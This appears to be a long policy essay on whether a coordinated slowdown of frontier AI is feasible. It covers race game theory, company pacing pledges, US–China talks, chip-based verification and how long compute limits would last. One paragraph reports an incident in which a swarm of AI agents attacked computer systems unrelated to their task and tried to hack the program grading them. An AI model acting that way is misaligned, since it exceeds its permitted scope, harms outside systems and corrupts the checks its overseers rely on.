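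Whether rivals would stop depends partly on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contends that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone. A government that understood this would have little reason to break a ban. This is a good argument if the danger is nearly certain and everyone can see that it is. But the companion concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it thought the risk was lower, and there is no sign yet that governments agree on how large the risk is.

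On cheating, Miotti stresses that few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible to satellites. But Miotti expects the resources needed for superintelligence to shrink, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible. The premise about cheating may therefore not hold today but could later, which is a reason to act soon if anyone is going to act.

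The premise about valuable technologies is a generalisation from history, and Grace thinks it is wrong. She gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Countries have also mostly avoided genetically modifying people, without any explicit agreement, even though it might make those countries more competitive. Grace adds that economic forces are often weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

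It matters, though, how closely these technologies resemble AI. Sharpe, who opposes building AGI for now, admits that many past agreements covered weapons or practices with little commercial value, and that AI may offer far greater economic and military rewards.

The premise about cost could become less true if AI frightens people or puts them out of work. Carlsmith considers a lack of political will the first and most important obstacle to serious restraint, but he expects that this could change dramatically as AI starts to affect people's lives directly. Political will could also weaken if people come to depend on AI before anything frightens them.

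### Is delay harder than alignment?

Grace replies more generally that her colleagues applied a double standard, because they treated enormous obstacles to alignment as a reason to work harder but enormous obstacles to delay as a reason to give up. She thinks it is far from obvious that slowing AI is much harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone builds an unsafe one.

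She also thinks people make slowing AI seem harder by imagining either terrorism or a perfect agreement among all nations. It could include many more ordinary measures. Funders could move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Companies could agree in advance on when they would delay a release. A journal could check a researcher's result and record who found it first, but withhold the details that would help others build on it.

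People can also act alike without signing a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them more beautiful, because it would look odd. If developers came to believe that unaligned superintelligence would kill them, they might avoid building it out of self-interest, as people avoid eating sand, rather than because a treaty required it. Disapproval from colleagues and customers might deter those who still thought they could profit from it.

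The best answer to Grace is that alignment and delay are different kinds of problem, so the same effort may achieve less on delay. Carlsmith calls restraint "an especially political problem" because it depends mainly on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He thinks restraint could therefore be harder to speed up with large amounts of AI labour, which may soon do much of the work on alignment.

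If one team solved alignment, it could publish the method for everyone to use, whereas a slowdown has to hold almost everywhere that someone could build dangerous AI. Companies with billions of dollars at stake will also fight a campaign for restraint, while a technical problem like alignment doesn't get harder because some people would prefer it to stay unsolved. And a few hundred researchers can make a serious attempt at alignment, but only governments can seriously pursue a treaty.

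This answer is a good reason to expect slower progress on delay, and perhaps to have more people work on alignment. But it doesn't justify ignoring delay, and Grace's main complaint was that people were ignoring it. Nobody yet knows whether alignment can be solved in the time available, and a delay would provide more time.

Carlsmith also borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares to show how much people can do when they try. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He thinks a similar effort could well be enough to restrain AI. But the Allies made most of that effort after their enemies had started invading other countries. With AI, an equally obvious warning might never come, or might come too late for people to do much.

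### Could belief in inevitability make itself true?

If enough people believe AI can't be delayed, they may act in ways that make delay impossible. Carlsmith illustrates this with a race between two countries. Suppose one country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If it expects the rival to race, it has a reason to race too, because winning would be slightly safer than losing and would give it more influence over the future. If it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it could easily prefer to hold back as well. What both countries do might therefore depend on what each expects of the other.

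Pessimism about a deal can also help make it infeasible by discouraging people from preparing for one. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under a US–China deal would take one or two years to get ready. If nobody develops it because a deal seems impossible, and an alarming accident in 2028 makes both governments want one, they won't be able to check each other's compliance.

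This is a strong reason to prepare even if a delay looks unlikely. Sharpe doesn't think a complete pause is currently feasible, or quite justified yet, but suggests agreeing now on which warning signs would justify one. Such an agreement requires much less of governments than a pause, and would save them from having to negotiate everything during a crisis.

Believing that delay is possible doesn't make it possible, however. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country or company that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. Against a rival like that, pessimism about voluntary restraint is accurate, and a country that stopped to set an example would lose its lead without getting the rival to stop. Whether the belief that delay is infeasible is self-fulfilling therefore depends on whether rivals would stop if they were confident that everyone else would.

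## Competition between companies and between states

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, makes the best-known argument that rivals would not stop building powerful AI. He argued that the recipe is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computation. If one company refuses to build them, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. In his view, the economic and military rewards are too large for anyone to persuade those countries to stop, and nobody has a meaningful way to force them.

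Although the recipe is simple, training the best models is so expensive that only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford it. Amodei's point about the recipe shows that one company achieves little by stopping alone, but it leaves open whether ten companies would achieve more by stopping together. Whether they could stop together depends partly on enforcement, which largely means inspecting chips and data centres, and partly on what each developer would choose if it thought the others might hold back.

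### When racing pays

Suppose each of two developers, which could be companies or countries, must either pace itself or race. The table shows how good each combination is for the developer making the choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual pacing is best for both developers, but a developer that paces alone does worst. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both developers want mutual pacing, but they will race unless they trust each other to pace.

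If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This is more than 4*p*, the value of pacing, however likely the rival is to pace, so a developer does better by racing even if it trusts its rival. In this situation, called the *prisoner's dilemma*, both developers race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paced.

In his January argument, Amodei treats the contest with authoritarian countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith's example, in which racing alone carries a 50% risk of extinction and mutual restraint only 10%, is closer to an assurance game. The difference depends largely on how dangerous a developer thinks racing is. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 6 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 10% values racing alone at 5.4, more than mutual restraint, and so faces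 a prisoner's dilemma. One who puts it at 50% values racing alone at 3, less than mutual restraint, and so faces an assurance game. Two rivals can therefore be playing different games. If one of them is sure to race, the other does better by racing too, because racing is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 0.

More rivals make trust harder. If a company has three competitors, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by racing, pacing makes sense only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all three will pace. If they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to pace. A milder slowdown makes trust easier, because a developer loses less by pacing alone. If pacing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, pacing would be the better choice once the chance that all the others pace passed one half.

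Developers also choose more than once, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that races while its rival paces gets 5 in that round, but the rival will then race too, and both will get 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, a developer's expected total is 4/(1 − *d*) from steady mutual pacing and 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) from racing first. Pacing is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more. This fails if a single round of racing could win the contest permanently, as many people fear recursive self-improvement could allow.

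Companies have one large advantage over countries because a government can change their payoffs. If a government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that races, the payoff for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 5 to 3, and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 0. Racing is then worth only 3*p*, which is never more than the 4*p* from pacing. No government can do this to the United States and China, so they would have to penalise each other.

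### How much safety a lead can buy

A developer has to decide how careful to be, not just whether to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper first released in 2013.

In one model, several teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees disaster, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

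Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *L*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *L* to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety at or below *L*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

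Extra teams can raise the chance of disaster by shrinking the best team's lead over the second best. For two bitter enemies whose skills fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third, which makes the chance of disaster two thirds. With five such teams, the average lead is one sixth, which makes the chance five sixths. The danger falls if skill matters more than risk-taking. When the skills of two teams range from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster is only about 23%.

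The paper's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. If the two bitter enemies with skills between 0 and 1 know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both skills, the chance rises to two thirds, because teams that know the race is close cut their safety almost to nothing.

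This counts slightly against a plan like Pachocki's, under which companies would set common limits by publishing how well their models predict text, because those figures would show each company how close its rivals are. However, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't make deals or check one another's safety, and shared measurements of capability would help companies do both. The paper's model is therefore more useful for predicting what happens without an agreement than for judging whether one is possible.

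### From promises to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is some evidence that the companies are playing an assurance game, in which a developer won't promise to slow down alone but will slow down if it can be confident that others will too. In January, Amodei complained that the company's voluntary rules kept turning out too rigid, because lines that seemed important when Anthropic drew them looked "silly in retrospect". In February, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June, it was saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

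In July, employees of several companies tried to build some of that confidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can matter a great deal in an assurance game, where companies that would all prefer to slow down together may keep racing just because each misjudges the others.

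On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

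Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that with current models, even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

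His plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

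*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. These companies rarely agree, and the speed of the endorsements suggests that at least some of their leaders had wanted to slow down but hadn't wanted to go first.

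In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Between January and September he gave up the claim that even a substantial slowdown is untenable, but he still accepts premise 3, which is about indefinite delay.

### What the companies did

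Companies can easily endorse a slower pace, so their later actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun working with them by November. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

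Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he sees this as an example of what he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Competition for recruits could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as giving evaluators access, but it seems less likely to make a company give up months of progress.

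On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord doesn't slow AI development, though it might make it safer.

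The first measures that impose a delay also came from Anthropic, on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI*, a newsletter post about the announcement, that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

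These delays are short. The length of task that AI can complete has lately doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate it grows by about 30% in six weeks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After seeing the numbers, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

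Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will become dangerously capable six generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within the range that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. For comparison, one of the AI Futures Project's proposals would impose a wait of nine months.

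Anthropic took these steps alone, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do, but it chose delays that a leading company can probably survive. Its six weeks of delay are evidence that competition leaves room for a little unilateral restraint. Anthropic asks for the longer waits only as a law that applies to everyone, which suggests that this room is small.

### Regulatory capture and the stock market

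Some critics think the companies' talk of danger is self-serving. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it. Large companies can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. A limit on the rate of progress might also help the companies that are already ahead. And an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is the sort of agreement competition law exists to prevent.

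Amodei gives the critics some support when he writes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he also points out that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Rules like these burden Anthropic and spare start-ups. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed the July statement.

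The companies' sincerity matters less for premise 3 than it may seem. If pacing protects the leaders' profits, they have a selfish reason to support it, which makes it more feasible. The same self-interest works against an indefinite stop. Under a ban, a company could keep selling its existing models, but it would have to tell investors that the much better models they were funding might never come.

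The stock market sharpens this conflict. ABC News reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been racing towards record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead in November, so it now has public shareholders who can sell if a delay costs them money. On 30 November the shares instead rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before. Investors may have approved of the delay or just been relieved that it was so short.

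### The United States and China

In his January essay, Amodei treated the democracies' lead over autocracies as a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Like a company, a country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as it is ahead, even if it slows down only slightly. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones (an invented figure). If they halve their speed and the Chinese companies don't slow down, the lead lasts 16 months, by which time the American companies are eight months behind their original schedule. If they slow down by only a quarter, the lead lasts 32 months, but the delay is still eight months.

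Denying China advanced chips could lengthen the American lead. The lead could also last longer if Chinese companies partly copy American models, because they will then improve more slowly when American companies do. But if the United States delays AI by much more than its lead, it will fall behind unless China slows down too.

Amodei has ranked possible agreements between the two countries by feasibility, according to ABC News. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be more difficult, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He thinks such a limit could nevertheless suit both sides, because slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and might make everyone much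 safer. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. This is an attempt to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by reducing what each side loses through restraint.

Chinese leaders have often sounded more open to international controls on AI than American ones. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that the technology must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's remark doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has a reason to favour rules that would restrain the one ahead. But the remark counts a little against Amodei's prediction that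 authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. That prediction is about how China would respond to an offer of mutual restraint, which neither government has publicly made.

The September visit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel through which each country can tell the other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as one of eight results. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal agreement on AI.

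In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

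The talks have not yet reached even the easiest of the agreements on Amodei's list. Sharing test methods is a smaller commitment than promising to run the tests, and a speed limit would be a much larger one than either. Further progress could be slow or fast. Washington and Moscow agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of setting up their hotline in 1963, but took nine years to agree on limits for missiles. Nine years is probably too long if transformative AI is less than ten years away. The incident channel could still shorten a later negotiation. If an accident made both governments want to slow down, officials who already exchange warnings would know whom to call and would share some understanding of the tests.

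## Whether a delay could be verified and how long it could last

Limiting the pace of AI development would require much more than a channel for exchanging warnings, because the US and Chinese governments would each want to know that no laboratory in the other country was secretly training a better model.

### Why chips are the easiest thing to control

Developers build better models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can easily be copied and carried across borders, but compute requires physical chips, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its proposals on compute. Since TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, inspectors could count new ones as they left the factory.

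The size of a data centre also affects how easily it can be detected. The Nvidia H100, the standard unit in proposals like these, draws about 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips needs 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity supplier. Sixteen chips need about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office. A treaty based on chips can therefore work only while dangerous AI requires large data centres. Harack and colleagues add that the best graphics cards in gaming computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those as well.

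Limiting training compute is also only an indirect way to limit danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds because AI safety is still too poorly understood to specify a better rule, such as approving a system on evidence that it is safe. Inspectors might be able to show that everyone had obeyed the limit without being able to show that it was low enough.

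### Six ways of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in a hidden data centre or in a known one that does more than its owner admits. The paper proposes six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

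| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What a chip has been running | A rival may not trust the company that made the chip | Some exist; new ones would take years |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Small pilots |
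| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for everything a data centre did | Unsolved technical problems | Mostly research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that don't match | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use already |

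The technical methods have to show that a developer followed the rules without revealing how its models work. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this:

1. While a data centre trains a model, trusted hardware turns the program and data into a short code called a *cryptographic commitment*. The code reveals nothing about them, but in practice nobody can find different data that would produce the same code.
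2. The developer later takes the program and data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there calculate the code again. If it matches, the developer has brought the true records.
4. The same computers then run the inspectors' tests, for instance to see whether the training exceeded the limit, and release only the results.

The tests can also stay secret, because developers who knew exactly what inspectors would ask could build a system that passed but violated the intent of the rules.

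In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They think devices attached to the outside of chips might take several months to develop and install. Older factories could make these devices, so rival countries could produce them together. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

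These estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty will have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. A simpler agreement might be ready sooner. But Harack and colleagues also assume that governments want verification to succeed and will pay for it.

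Engineers have since made some progress. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation without exposing the data. The demonstration relied on *confidential computing*, a security feature of the newest AI chips. Chipmakers designed this feature for commercial customers, and Harack warns that it might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

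Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Its equipment taps the network and repeats some of the calculations to check that they match what the operator declared. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a start-up called Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat verification equipment on its servers, and the team publishes the failures as well as the successes. This work is useful, but a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and both firms would benefit from government demand for verification.

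A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on people reporting violations. Whether they would do so depends on how many know about a violation and how loyal they are to their government. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the government picks loyal staff and punishes leaks severely, so that each person's chance is only 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Whistleblowers could give useful assurance about an open society but much less about a closed one, where detection would depend more on foreign intelligence agencies.

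### What the draft treaty would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement among a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence from being built prematurely. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to large groups of chips. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant devices that might later reduce the need for inspections.

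The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much computation to train R1, which it released in January 2025.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²².

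Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold, through sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use and surprise inspections. Old chips would still matter after new ones vastly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. At the same assumed speed, 10,000 missing H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

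Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but they can't stop a country from openly leaving the treaty. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A country that left could therefore start training almost immediately. If the treaty instead required destroying the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft relies on sanctions, and ultimately on unspecified measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

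The draft also has a gap that has become more serious since its publication in November 2025. It restricts training but mostly lets people run existing models. It acknowledges that this would no longer be enough once developers had trained a model that could substantially automate AI research. That point may have arrived, since METR guessed in autumn 2026 that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Inspectors would then have to determine both whether a chip was training or running a model and whether a running model was being used to serve customers or to design its successor. Those two uses may look much the same from outside the data centre.

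### How long a limit on compute would last

The main objection to relying on compute is that algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor and prevent than the use of chips, so any compute outside the controls becomes more powerful over time. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year.

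Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 times as much compute as the treaty allows. If efficiency triples every year, the same system would take about 33 times the limit after one year and 11 times after two. After about 4.2 years, someone could build it without breaking the limit. In general, the limit lasts for

ln(*R*) / ln(*a*) years,

where *R* is the number of times the permitted compute that a dangerous system would need at the start, and *a* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts only two years.

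Tenfold growth is plausible. Cotra's analysis suggests that Anthropic's methods are now improving two to three times as fast as before. If the old rate was a tripling each year, the new rate is between 9-fold and 27-fold a year. A hundredfold margin would last 2.1 years at the lower rate and 1.4 years at the higher one.

A related calculation shows what would happen if governments froze compute at today's level instead of cutting it. Let *g* be the factor by which compute would otherwise have grown each year. Without a freeze, compute and efficiency together would multiply developers' effective resources by *g* × *a* each year. With a freeze, they would grow only by *a*. Reaching any particular level would then take

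1 + ln(*g*) / ln(*a*)

times as long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has lately grown about 2.5-fold a year. If compute for training would have grown at the same rate and efficiency triples, a freeze makes the wait about 1.8 times as long. Someone who expected a dangerous system in ten years would gain a little over eight years, but someone who expected one in two years would gain only 20 months.

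| Yearly growth in efficiency | How long a hundredfold margin lasts | How much longer the wait is if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 6 times as long |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 3.3 times as long |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.8 times as long |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1.4 times as long |

Slowing research extends a delay more than tightening the limit does. If efficiency triples every year, a limit ten times as strict lasts only 2.1 years longer. Keeping the original limit but slowing efficiency growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year would add more than seven years.

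The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. If efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep it equally safe, and it would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. After that, they would have to monitor ordinary computers. The people who drafted the treaty doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

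### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations assume that efficiency grows at a fixed rate. But researchers need compute for their experiments, and the threefold estimate comes from a period when they had more of it almost every year. If a treaty took much of that compute away, efficiency would probably grow more slowly and the limit would last longer.

AI could have the opposite effect if companies are allowed to keep running models that are already good at research, because efficiency might then grow faster than it did when people did all the work. Which effect is larger depends on how far clever ideas can replace large experiments, and nobody has tested that under anything like a treaty.

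Progress may also come in jumps. The *transformer*, the neural network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate cited in the draft treaty. A discovery of that size would shorten the limit's useful life by 1.8 years, perhaps without warning. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that the limit would never apply to it.

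However, a secret project can only use methods it knows about. If the leading companies stopped publishing their discoveries and guarded them well, a government that had hidden some chips would have to steal those methods or rediscover them with far fewer experiments. This may partly explain why the AI Futures Project expects such a government to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. For a hundredfold margin to last ten years, the efficiency of the methods available to that government would have to grow by less than about 1.6-fold a year.

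*R* is the greatest uncertainty, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. If efficiency triples every year, the limit lasts 2.1 years if such a system needs ten times the permitted compute, and 8.4 years if it needs 10,000 times as much. A limit on compute alone could plausibly support a delay of several years, but not an indefinite one unless algorithmic progress nearly stops.

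The draft treaty tries to slow that progress by banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

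These measures might work against large organised projects, but they would work less well against a few people with a good idea. Counting skilled people also becomes less useful as AI gets better at research. Governments could still restrict the use of AI for such research, but they would again need to know what every large data centre was doing. They would also have to watch scientists much more closely, which has its own political dangers.

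Other countries could also shorten a delay. The draft suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made a deal but didn't enforce it elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years before developers in another country caught up with them.

### Evidence from chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for several years, which gives some evidence of what happens when developers can't get all the compute they want. Chinese companies partly avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to end this.

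Data centres that use advanced chips based on US technology now need a licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. They must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, as a treaty inspector would want. The US government also requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there may pass them on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at roughly 750 H100s, almost fifty times what the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

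The Chinese company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

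A doubling of Moonshot's wait between releases would be close to the 1.8-fold increase in the calculation above, but this may be a coincidence. Moonshot would lose compute it already uses, not just stop getting more. The time between releases is also a poor measure of progress, since a company could release fewer models and improve each one more. The doubling is so far only a forecast by one company, reported a week after the rule took effect.

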